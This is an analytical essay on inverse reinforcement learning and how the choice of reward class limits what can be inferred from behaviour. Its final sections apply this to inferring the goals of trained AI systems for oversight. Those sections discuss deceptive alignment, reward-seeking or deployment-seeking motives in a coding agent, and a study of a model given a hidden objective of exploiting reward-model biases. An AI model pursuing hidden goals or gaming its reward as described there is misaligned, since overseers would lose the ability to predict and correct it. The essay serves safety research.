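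Zhang and colleagues also show that the distance between two policies may be a poor measure of the difference in their rewards. They compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a very large model, with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its output, using problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The distributions of answer lengths alone differed by 30 per cent in total variation, so any bound based on the distance between the policies must allow for an accuracy gap of at least 30 percentage points. The actual gap was 5.5 points.

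In another test, they distilled two different 7-billion-parameter experts into the same small model. The first expert raised the small model's average AIME score from 25.0 to 32.8 per cent, while the second raised it only to 27.1 per cent. The estimated bound was lower for the first expert, as the theory predicts, but two experts are a small sample.

### Wrong models of the expert's behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to determine which errors in a learner's behaviour model are harmless. Let f be that model and g the process that actually generates the behaviour, each of which turns a reward into a policy. With unlimited data, the learner observes g(R*) and settles on some reward R_H for which

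f(R_H) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to g if every such R_H is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires R_H and R* to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to any error under either standard. The Boltzmann model, by contrast, is robust under the weaker standard to any process that gives every action some probability and the optimal actions the highest probability. Under the stronger standard, it is robust only to a wrong value of β, the parameter for how reliably the expert picks the better option, and the maximal causal entropy model is robust only to a wrong weight on its bonus for randomness.

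The difference between the standards matters when the best option is unavailable. Suppose three routes are worth 3, 2 and 0, and a driver takes the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent. A Boltzmann learner correctly identifies the best route but infers that the other two are equally good. If the best route is closed, the learner has no basis for choosing the route worth 2 over the one worth 0.

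None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. Suppose a learner assumes γ = 0.99 and considers a reward that adds 99 for entering a village and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. Together these terms are worth 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 per visit, so the learner predicts the same driving with or without them, and demonstrations cannot rule them out. If the correct discount factor is 0.95, they are worth 99 − 0.95 × 100 = 4 per visit, and the learned reward may favour a detour through the village.

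Skalse and Abate extend the framework to a restricted reward class that contains the true reward, R*. The conditions for robustness carry over almost unchanged, but a small enough class can remove some of the failures. For example, if the class contains only rewards for a single transition, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. A class without features for entering and leaving the village would exclude the misleading reward. But shrinking the class also makes it more likely to exclude R*.

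These standards cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They remove the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains to length 1 and take half the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. An ordinary distance would be misleading because multiplying a reward by ten can move it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies.

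They conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the inferred reward. They assume throughout that the true and learned rewards both belong to the reward class, so these errors occur even when the reward is realizable.

### An expert explained by a nearby reward

Some guarantees still hold when the expert departs from the assumed behaviour model. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that chooses the conditions under which the expert demonstrates, such as the road surface in a driving simulator. They assume that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert is noisily optimal, with a known noise level.

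After n rounds of m demonstrations each, the worst loss across the available conditions shrinks roughly as 1/(nm). Under new conditions, parts of the reward that none of the available conditions reveals may cause further loss. Choosing the conditions well saves many demonstrations. In a test with 100 random mazes, a learner that always picked the most informative maze needed 20 demonstrations to reach a loss that took 100 when it went through the mazes in turn.

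If the assumed noise level is wrong, the guarantees still hold, with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. The same idea might extend to a reward just outside the feature span. Over H steps, a representation error of ε_R changes the difference in return between any two policies by at most 2Hε_R. An expert who is optimal for the true reward is therefore within 2Hε_R of optimal for the best-fitting reward ŵ·φ, and the learner could treat the expert as slightly suboptimal for a reward in the class.

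Villin and colleagues mention a wrong noise level rather than a missing feature, so this extrapolates from their result. If it holds, the loss under ŵ·φ grows by some multiple of 2Hε_R, and converting back to the true reward adds at most another 2Hε_R. The nearby reward must also be close to the true reward on the new roads, where the learner will use it. For the driver who avoids level crossings, a reward that fits well on roads without crossings can be wrong by 5 at the first crossing the car reaches.

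## What is gained and lost by enlarging the reward class

If the true reward may lie outside the class, the obvious remedy is to enlarge it. The largest class contains every bounded function of the state and action. A learner that uses it needs no list of features, but it can no longer be guaranteed to do better than the expert.

### Allowing every bounded reward

Suppose the reward can take any value from −1 to 1 at each state-action pair, and scale each policy's occupancy measure d_π so that it sums to 1. The learner's worst shortfall is then

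max over r of [ J(π_E; r) − J(π; r) ] = (1/(1−γ)) · Σ over (s, a) of |d_E(s, a) − d_π(s, a)|.

The reward that attains this maximum is 1 wherever the expert goes more often than the learner and −1 wherever the learner goes more often. If γ = 0.99 and the learner spends 1 per cent of its discounted time differently from the expert, the sum is 0.02 and the worst shortfall is 2, out of a range of 200.

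This bound covers preferences that a short list of features misses. Steering into another lane is a state-action pair, so a learner that is close to the expert by this measure changes lanes about as often as the expert does. This protects the passenger who hates swerving. In the four-route example, the learner can no longer prefer route D, because D passes over a level crossing that the expert never visits.

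However, the sum is zero only if the learner visits every pair exactly as often as the expert, which requires copying the expert's policy in every state the expert reaches. Any other policy does worse than the expert under some reward in the class. Syed and Schapire's learner could improve on the driver who tried to hit other cars because their class excluded rewards that favor collisions. The unrestricted class includes those rewards, so the learner has to reproduce the driver's 2.23 collisions a second. The unrestricted class is the extreme case of listing every feature along with its negation.

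Even the largest class assumes that the reward depends only on the present state and action. If a passenger minds only the third swerve in a minute, no function in the class can express the passenger's reward unless the state includes the recent swerves.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016) prove in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that inferring a reward from the unrestricted class and then optimising it produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. They work with costs, which are negative rewards, and assume an expert who maximises return plus a bonus for randomness.

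The proof treats inverse reinforcement learning as the dual of a constrained optimisation problem, which is to find the most random policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's at every state-action pair. The inferred costs are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints. An unrestricted class allows a separate multiplier for each pair. If the costs must be weighted sums of k features, only k constraints remain, and the learner matches the expert's expected total for each feature instead of the whole occupancy measure.

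Ho and Ermon criticise the older methods on this ground, writing that a policy that beats the expert under every cost in the class need not equal the expert unless the true cost lies in the class. They are judging the methods by whether the learner imitates the expert. Even when the class contains the true cost, a learner can beat the expert under every cost in it and still behave differently, which is what Syed and Schapire wanted.

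Exact matching is impractical in a large environment. The recordings contain only a tiny fraction of the possible state-action pairs, and a learner that matched them exactly would have to avoid all the others. Ho and Ermon therefore relax the constraints with a penalty on cost functions that leads to a simple procedure called GAIL. It alternates between training a neural network, the discriminator, to classify state-action pairs as the learner's or the expert's, and changing the learner's policy to make its behaviour harder to classify. With an ideal discriminator, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal.

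Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts trained on known costs. Two of the methods they compared it with used the linear classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire. On three simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, these two methods mostly came close to the expert, and GAIL did better still. On a four-legged walking task, both did worse than random actions. GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance on the harder tasks. On a humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60 per cent. The larger class fixed failures caused by the linear classes. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert on the true cost.

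### A reward that restates the policy

An unrestricted class can fit almost any behaviour, and the fitted reward may then contain nothing beyond the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a simple proof for the maximum-entropy model. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and define

r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

Under this reward, the entropy-regularised value of every state is zero, and the optimal policy is π itself. A learner can therefore solve the unrestricted problem by copying the expert's action probabilities and taking their logarithms.

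Suppose a driver turns left towards the coast 90 per cent of the time and right towards a quarry 10 per cent of the time. The reward is −0.11 for turning left and −2.30 for turning right. If roadworks then swap the destinations, the values are still zero everywhere. A learner that plans with this reward therefore still turns left 90 per cent of the time and now usually arrives at the quarry. A class limited to rewards for the place reached would have excluded this reward.

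The reward log π is good enough for comparing policies on the original roads. For changed roads or a changed discount factor, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* adds a condition that selects a single reward from those that fit. For example, the designer may specify that doing nothing has a reward of zero in every state. The selected reward is the true one only if the true reward meets the same condition.

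### Moment classes

A designer can also choose a class between a short feature list and the set of all functions. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) analyses this choice for tasks of T steps. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses a function f from a class F to maximise the difference between the learner's and the expert's expected total of f. The expected total of f under a policy is called a moment, so feature expectations are moments too.

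If F contains the true reward and the negative of each of its members, the learner's true shortfall is at most the largest difference over F. Swamy and colleagues show that a learner that solves the game to within ε per step falls short by at most 2Tε over T steps. For a minute of driving at ten steps a second, with ε = 0.01 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 12, while the total reward can vary over a range of 1,200. The bound holds for any algorithm that solves the game and for any number of states.

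They state in their introduction that the class must include the expert's objective. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) likewise requires the true reward to belong to the function class, and *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) requires the corresponding class to contain the expert's value function when the learner matches values instead of rewards. None of these conditions bounds the loss when the true reward is outside the class. The earlier argument about representation error does, by adding 2Tε_R to the bound.

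Because F includes the negatives of its reward functions, the learner is not guaranteed to outperform the expert. The same is true with Syed and Schapire's doubled features. Swamy (2021) states in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* that the goal is to match the expert.

A well-chosen class can still help the learner ignore irrelevant differences. In a toy test by Swamy and colleagues, an expert flies a drone through a forest, sometimes passing a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that matched the average action flew straight into the first tree. Another learner got through by matching moments that depend on whether the drone swerves away from a tree, but not on the direction. To choose those moments, the designer had to know that the direction didn't matter.

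### Norm, smoothness and network size

With a finite number of demonstrations, a method that uses an unrestricted reward class cannot tell that two recordings come from the same driver. If the state gives the car's position to the millimetre, the recordings will hardly ever share a state. When they share none, the class contains a function that is 1 on every state in one recording and −1 on every state in the other, so the measured distance between the recordings is as large as possible. A usable class must exclude such functions, but this can also exclude the true reward.

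Kernel methods limit how fast a reward may change between similar state-action pairs. A kernel K(x, y) measures the similarity of two pairs, and the norm of a reward function replaces the length of the weight vector w used for linear rewards. In AdRIL, an algorithm by Swamy and colleagues, the estimated cost at a point is its average similarity to the learner's past behaviour minus its average similarity to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's Cauchy–Schwarz argument also applies here, so the learner's shortfall relative to the expert is at most the norm of the true reward times the distance between the two policies' average kernel functions.

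If a passenger wants the car to stay on its side of a lane marking, the reward may fall by 1 over a centimetre. With a Gaussian kernel one metre wide, a function of norm 1 can change by only about 0.01 over that distance. The class must therefore allow norms of at least 100, which makes the guarantee for any given policy 100 times weaker than with a bound of 1. If the reward drops abruptly at the marking, no norm is large enough because every function in the class is continuous. The representation error is then at least half the drop.

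For neural networks, the corresponding limits are the size of the network and of its weights. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the result about matching occupancy measures and notes that it requires an unrestricted cost class. The discriminators in Ho and Ermon's experiments had two hidden layers of 100 units. A network of that size can represent far more rewards than a weighted sum of 15 features can, but nobody can list the ones it leaves out.

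Theorists measure the size of such a class by its covering number, the number of functions needed to put one within a chosen distance of every member. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the error from limited data in terms of the logarithm of this number, and *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also uses it for infinite reward classes. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), the sufficient number of expert trajectories is of order

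H · log(N_R/δ) / ε,

where H is the number of steps, N_R the covering number of the reward class and δ the probability of failure.

For weighted sums of d features, log N_R grows roughly in proportion to d and only logarithmically with the limit on the weights. Going from 15 features to 10,000 therefore multiplies the bound on the number of demonstrations by about 670, ignoring logarithmic factors. Collecting that many may be feasible, but the extra demonstrations do not show whether the true reward is in the class.

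### Returning every compatible reward

A learner can copy behaviour without settling on a reward, but to plan in a new environment it needs a reward, or at least the set of rewards that remain possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) computes this set from several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit ε_k on how far its behaviour falls short of the optimum, and the set contains the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its limit. These conditions are linear, so for small problems a linear program can search the set.

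The reward class contains only nonnegative rewards that sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. This excludes very little, since adding a constant to any bounded reward and rescaling it puts it into this form without changing how it ranks policies. The risk of excluding the true reward comes instead from the declared limits on how suboptimal each demonstrator is. The proofs assume that these limits do not exclude any reward the method is meant to recover, but if someone overstates a demonstrator's skill, the limits can permanently exclude the true reward.

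Understating the demonstrators' skill is safer, but the conditions may then exclude almost no rewards. Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with five actions, which has 2,000 state-action pairs, and set the limit on every demonstrator's shortfall at 0.1. A demonstrator's shortfall cannot exceed the largest entry of the reward, so every reward with no entry above 0.1 passes, whatever the demonstrators do. This includes all rewards spread evenly over ten or more pairs.

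The set always contains the constant reward, under which all policies are equally good. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues select the reward in the set that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy, which they assume to be much worse. The grid contained 20 portals, and in one test each demonstrator knew how to use only one of them. Under the selected reward, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, while under a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. This is good evidence that combining partial experts can work, although the improvement is partly due to the selection rule, and a constant reward would have scored zero, the best possible value, on the same measure.

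They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic problems with five demonstrators, each competent with one of five tools. The learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

One theorem by Kim and colleagues guarantees recovery even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. It requires that every seriously wrong reward conflict with some demonstrator whose declared limit is only slightly above their actual shortfall under a suitable correct reward. Someone must therefore know the demonstrators' skill quite accurately. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unknown in practice and suggest tuning them using validation performance.

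### A larger set on a new road

Enlarging the set of possible rewards can raise the worst-case regret of a policy but never lower it, because the maximum is taken over more rewards. In the four-route example, with features for progress and comfort only, the minimax-regret rule chose an uncomfortable route on a new road without crossings. That route's computed regret was zero, but its true regret was 6.

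Now add the missing hazard feature and let each weight lie between −1 and 1. The expert's choice of route E implies

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ ≤ 0 (E against D)

w₃ ≤ 0 (E against F)

2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 (E against S).

The true weights, rescaled to (0.2, 0.2, −1), satisfy all three conditions, but so do (0, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 0), which give comfort opposite weights. On the new road, the comfortable route has progress and comfort totals of (4, 6), and the uncomfortable one has (4, 0). The minimax-regret policy now chooses each route with probability 1/2, with a worst-case regret of 3. Its true regret is 0.6 under the rescaled weights, or 3 under the driver's original weights.

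The maximin policy takes the comfortable route with probability 1/3, which gives the same average totals as the expert's old route, (4, 2). Its value is 2(2w₁ + w₂), which cannot be negative because the expert preferred E to staying at home. Any other mixture has a negative value under some reward in the set, so the maximin policy again matches the expert's totals, even though the new road makes a better policy available. Its true regret, under the original weights, is 4.

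Both rules do better than the learner without the hazard feature, and their worst-case figures are now valid. But the figures are weak and depend on the range allowed for the weights. If the weights could range from −2 to 2, the worst-case regret would double to 6. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that without any limit on the rewards, the worst-case regret is infinite for every policy. They also say that the choice of limit introduces an unclear bias and that the worst-case policy is generally hard to compute.

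Their alternative is to minimise average regret, which amounts to planning with the average reward in a bounded part of the set. The result depends on how much each reward counts in the average. In the driving example, if every weight vector in the set counts equally, the average weight on comfort is about −0.2, and the learner takes the uncomfortable route with a true regret of 6. Lazzati and Metelli reject equal weighting over a cube of rewards because it makes some expert policies more likely than others before any demonstration. They construct a set that removes this bias and derive a formula for its average reward. Planning with that reward gives a definite policy, but there is no guarantee on how badly the policy can do under the true reward.

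### Teaching the missing feature

The hazard feature helped because someone knew to add it. Haug and colleagues propose an algorithm in which a teacher adds one feature per round, choosing from a fixed list the feature that most reduces the teaching risk. This risk is the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner cannot register. After each addition, the learner trains a new policy on demonstrations using its enlarged feature set.

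Suppose a car registers only progress, and the true weights on progress, comfort and the level crossing are (1, 1, −5), scaled to length 1. The teaching risk is 0.98. Adding comfort lowers it to 0.96, while adding the level crossing lowers it to 0.19, so the algorithm adds the crossing first. Adding a feature might mean installing a sensor in a car or pointing out something a human learner had overlooked.

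Haug and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the next feature in 100 runs, each with a new grid of the same kind as in their other experiment and a new list of 70 randomly generated teachable features. Choosing features to reduce the teaching risk did significantly better than choosing them at random, and slightly worse than choosing the feature that led to the best performance in the next round. That last method has to simulate the learner's training once for every remaining feature, so it takes far longer and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

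The faster rule still requires the teacher to know the whole MDP, the true weights and what the learner can register. A teacher free to choose any feature could supply the true reward as a single new feature and immediately reduce the risk to zero. Haug and colleagues exclude this by fixing the list of available features, arguing that sensors are costly and people need features they can interpret. The method therefore suits a teacher who knows the true reward but can communicate only part of it, and does not help a designer who is still trying to find out what the reward should be.

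### Learning a feature from a person

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, ask less of the teacher. Their robot arm starts with a few known features and asks for help when its estimate of the person's rationality is low. The person then provides feature traces. To teach distance from a laptop, for instance, she places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with how far it is, then repeats this from other starting points.

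The feature should fall steadily along each trace, so every pair of states in a trace gives the robot a comparison. Ten traces of 20 states yield 1,900 comparisons, plus 90 from matching the starts and ends of different traces. A small neural network learns a feature that fits these comparisons, allowing for some human error. The robot adds this feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update the weight.

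Bobu and colleagues report that the resulting rewards generalise better, and need less human input, than rewards learned by a neural network from full demonstrations. The person has specified which aspect of the situation the correction was about, which demonstrations leave implicit. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn before they start work. In that setting, the person has to teach every feature separately before demonstrating the task, and no failed correction reveals what is missing.

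The method needs no numerical reward, but the person must know what they care about and be able to demonstrate it in isolation. A passenger can drive away from a level crossing but cannot move the car from rain into dry weather. The feature must also be a function of the robot's recorded state. Swerving would qualify only if the state included the previous lane.

A detailed state does not remove the need for a designer's judgement either. The robot's raw state consisted of 27 position coordinates for its joints and the objects around it, plus the orientation of its hand. Training on both together was difficult because the network picked up accidental correlations between them. Bobu and colleagues therefore report results with only one kind of input at a time, so someone had already decided which kind was relevant to the feature.

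## Candidate classes for the goals of neural-network AI systems

A car that learns from a driver chooses its own policy and can copy the driver if in doubt. Someone who observes a trained AI system doesn't choose the policy, because the system does. The observer has a record of the system's past behaviour and wants to know whether its conduct in new situations will be acceptable under every goal that fits the record.

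Let C be the set of goals in some class that fit the record, and let π_g be the policy that a system with goal g would follow in the new situation. The observer can choose a precaution u, such as limited permissions or a monitor, and measures the damage D by their own standard. The worst case is

B(u) = max over g in C of D(π_g, u).

As in Lazzati and Metelli's inequality, the damage is at most B(u) if the system's actual goal g* is in C and π_g* correctly predicts what the system will do. The observer cannot make up for a very large class by copying past behaviour, because there is none to copy in a situation without precedent.

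### Four tests for a class

In the driving examples, the reward class was the span of the features. A class of candidate goals for a neural network would have to pass four tests before B(u) could support a decision. The tests, which are based on the proofs for feature-based learners, and the verdicts on each class are original analysis.

Every goal in the class must be defined over a fixed domain that includes the new situations as well as the old ones. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" are the same goal in those mazes. They require different behavior once the doors are blue and other objects are red, so the observer has to state the goal in terms that cover both kinds of maze.

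*Membership.* The system's actual goal must be in the class, which presupposes that it has one.

*Restriction.* Behaviour must be able to rule out some goals, including goals that would lead to harm in the new situation.

If the actual goal is only near the class, the observer needs a bound on the residual, which is the difference between the goal and the nearest member of the class. The evidence for this bound must not come from the same record used to infer the goal. If that record covers only mazes with red doors, for example, the residual can be zero in all of them and large elsewhere.

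A small residual is also more dangerous here than it was for Abbeel and Ng's learner, whose loss grew in proportion to it. A system that is nearly indifferent between a safe plan and a harmful one can switch between them when its goal changes slightly, and the damage then jumps. Let ĝ be the nearest goal in the class and ε the largest gap between ĝ and g* in any state, old or new. By the same derivation that gave 2ε_R/(1−γ), the safe plan still beats every harmful policy π under g* if

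J(π_safe; ĝ) − J(π; ĝ) > 2ε/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the safe plan needs a lead of more than 2.

| Class | Fixed domain | Membership | Restriction | Residual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards on states and actions | yes, given the states | only for Markov goals | none | not needed for Markov goals |
| Weighted sums of named outcomes | if the definitions carry over | unknown | good | none |
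| Weighted sums of activation features | yes, for one fixed network | unknown | poor if there are many features | none |
| Training reward and known proxies | partly | unknown | good | none |
| Rewards of low complexity | yes, given the states | plausible | poor in the worst case | none |
| All computable utility functions | yes, given the outcomes | if there is a goal | none | not needed if there is a goal |
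| Partly specified goals | yes, given the outcomes | easier | depends on the specification | must be part of it |

### All rewards

If the class contains every reward on states and actions, one member always fits the record:

R(s, a) = 1 if the system takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise.

Any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives the maximum of 1 at every step where the system follows that policy. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that perfect IRL would recover from a system's behaviour its *behavioural objective*. They write that even a bottle cap arguably has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but that knowing this is neither interesting nor useful.

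Suppose the new situation contains states that the system has never visited. The observer can modify the reward above by assigning 1 to any action in each new state, including the most harmful one, and the modified reward still fits the record perfectly. So for every possible behavior in the new states, some consistent reward predicts it, and B(u) equals the worst damage that any policy could do under the precaution u.

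That figure can still be useful. A sandbox with no network connection might keep it low, but the low figure would then be due entirely to the sandbox, and the observer could have skipped the inference.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The class of all rewards on states and actions also cannot express some tasks. These rewards are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the present state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task that a designer might have in mind: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. For each kind, it gives an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. For example, an agent on a grid might be free to choose any direction as long as it always moves the same way. No Markov reward makes the four policies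 that do this strictly better than all others.

Another of their examples translates easily into driving. A trip has two legs, and the driver can take the coast road (C) or the motorway (M) on each. The driver wants the coast exactly once and doesn't mind when. Under a Markov reward, what the driver earns on one leg does not depend on the road taken on the other, so

V(CM) + V(MC) = V(CC) + V(MM).

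If CM and MC both have the highest possible value, the two sides can be equal only if CC and MM have it too. Suppose an observer assumes a Markov reward and an optimal driver. If the observer sees the driver sometimes take CM and sometimes MC, they will conclude that the driver is indifferent between the roads. They will then expect the driver to take the coast both ways on some trips, which this driver never does.

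In small environments, there is often no reward that makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether such a reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had none. The share of sets that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

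None of this conflicts with the trivial reward for a single policy. Problems arise when the system treats several policies as equally good, or when its ranking of the policies it does not follow matters. Both cases are relevant to an observer, who wants to know what the system would do if it could not follow its usual policy.

When a reward depends on earlier events, as it does for the passenger who minds only the third swerve, one remedy is to add the relevant history to the state. A language model's state already includes the whole conversation. But Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

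Some preferences cannot be expressed as an expected reward even when the state includes the full history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which Markov rewards can express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks, where modal tasks concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, suppose a risk-sensitive agent scores a plan by its average outcome minus the variance. A certain 0 scores 0, a certain 2 scores 2, and an even chance of 0 or 2 also scores 0, since its average and variance are both 1. The agent is therefore indifferent between the gamble and the certain 0, but any expected reward that ranks the certain 2 above the certain 0 must place the gamble strictly between them.

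Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. An observer who fits one reward in a test environment and another in deployment may therefore fit both perfectly without finding a goal that carries over. For finite environments that share their states and actions, a linear program can decide in polynomial time whether a common reward exists, which makes the check practical for a gridworld but not for a language model.

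### Named outcomes

A shorter list of candidates is more restrictive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

Suppose an observer allows two outcomes, collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end, with weights w_c and w_r. In the training levels the agent gets both or neither, so its success shows only that

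w_c + w_r ≥ 0.

More training levels would add no new inequality, but one level with the coin on the left and the end equally far away on the right would add a second. If the agent runs right in that level, w_r ≥ w_c, and the observer can discard every goal that gives the coin more weight than the end. The class of all rewards lacks this kind of restriction.

The reward class may also not contain what explains the agent's behavior. The agent may have a habit of pressing right rather than wanting either outcome, and this habit would show only in a level where the way to the end first leads left. An observer who thought of the habit could add it as a third feature, just as the designer of the driving features could have added lane changes, but nothing in the first two levels would have prompted the addition.

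### Features read from activations

With a network, unlike a human driver, an observer can take features from the activations, which are the numerical values the internal units take for each input. The observer uses the activations as the list of features, h(s, a), and considers all goals of the form w·h(s, a). The domain is then fixed, since the network produces activations for any input it receives. If the network computes something like a goal, the quantities the goal depends on are presumably among the activations.

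However, the class of rewards linear in a network's activation features may be too large to restrict anything. If the feature vectors of the observed state-action pairs are linearly independent, some choice of weights gives those pairs any rewards. For example, 1,000 observed decisions with two options each give 2,000 feature vectors. If the network has 4,096 activation features, these vectors are usually independent, so the class contains a reward of 1 for each action the network took and 0 for each it rejected. The class then fits the record as trivially as the class of all rewards does. Limiting the size or number of the weights would help, but the observer must then justify the limits.

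Some evidence suggests that relevant features exist. Researchers at Anthropic studied a Llama language model that had been altered to have a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, they had found a feature related to reinforcement learning in the original model. This feature was active when the altered model exploited those biases, while simple tests of the model's outputs failed to uncover the objective. The researchers are unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who did not already know what to look for.

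A feature can also be active without being part of the goal. A model that detected a flaw in the scoring and reported it would presumably activate the same feature as a model that exploited the flaw. To tell these cases apart, the observer would have to change the feature and watch how the model's choices change, and the experiment would still cover only features on the list.

### The training reward and its known proxies

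The training process is one source of candidate goals. Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion that training optimises the *base objective*. A trained network may itself run an optimisation process, in which case they call it a *mesa-optimizer* and its goal the *mesa-objective*. Because training selects networks that score well, a mesa-objective should agree with the base objective on the training data. The natural class therefore contains the training reward and the proxies that coincide with it there, such as a reward for reaching red objects instead of doors when every door in training is red.

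A class like this is small, and a few well-chosen tests can rule out most of it, but it includes only the goals its compiler thought of. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* starts with an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, a case that safety researchers often discuss. The essay argues that similar motives are about as plausible or more so. For example, an AI might seek strong reinforcement for each action, or it might want developers to deploy it, regardless of its reward.

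Consider a coding agent whose training reward is the number of tests that its code passes. The agent may write the same patch whether it wants to fix the bug, pass the tests or be deployed. If the tests are faulty, the first two goals lead to different behavior. If the agent believes that its overseers would keep a more cautious model, the third goal leads to different behavior from both. An observer whose candidate class contains only the first two goals could run faulty tests for months and correctly conclude which of them fits the agent's behavior better, without learning anything about the third.

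Hubinger and colleagues also describe *deceptive alignment*, a case in which the whole approach fails. A system with an unrelated goal models the base objective and pursues it only as a means to its own goal, for as long as this works. Good performance in training is then weak evidence of what that goal is. If the observer leaves such goals out of the class, the membership test fails. If the observer includes them, the record rules out almost none of them, and B(u) rises towards its value for the class of all rewards.

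### Rewards of low complexity

An observer could assume that the goal is simple, meaning that it has a short description, instead of listing possible goals. Skalse and Abate sketch how this assumption could support a probabilistic guarantee. Let 𝓡 be a set of rewards that contains the true reward R* with probability at least 1 − δ, for example all rewards below some complexity threshold. Suppose the learner returns a member of 𝓡 whenever one fits the data, and its behaviour model is ε-robust on 𝓡. Roughly, this means that any reward in 𝓡 that the learner might infer from the behaviour is within ε of the true one. Then the learned reward is within ε of R* with probability at least 1 − δ.

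If C comes from a class that contains g* with probability 1 − δ, the bound B(u) holds with at least that probability, provided that the behaviour model is right. This helps because the observer can assume that the class contains g* with high probability instead of with certainty. Skalse and Abate offer the low-complexity case as an informal illustration and do not estimate δ for any actual system.

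ε-robustness is hard to achieve across new situations. The goals "collect coins" and "collect coins until a certain date and avoid them afterwards" lead to the same behaviour before that date. Specifying a day within the next 90 years takes about 15 bits (2¹⁵ is 32,768 days), and specifying the switch from collecting to avoiding takes a few more. A class that allows goals slightly more complex than the true one therefore contains thousands of goals that fit the behaviour observed so far but later reverse.

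How much this matters depends on how the observer uses simplicity. A prior that halves a goal's weight for each additional bit gives each switching goal less than a thirty-thousandth of the plain goal's weight, but a worst-case analysis over the class does not discount goals for complexity. To exclude all the switching goals from the class, the observer would have to set the complexity threshold less than about 15 bits above the complexity of g*, without knowing g*.

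### The simplicity objection

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a different objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and the planner p, their term for the behaviour model, contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner knows the person's policy π completely and has to find a pair with p(R) = π.

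Several useless pairs qualify:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.

A short program can construct each of the useless pairs (p, R) from π. Any pair that fits also produces π when p is applied to R, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. The complexity of the useless pairs is therefore within a small constant of the minimum. A preference for simplicity does not determine the sign of the reward either. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair that reverses both, and its description is about as short. The reversed pair portrays the person as pursuing the opposite of what they want and systematically failing to get it.

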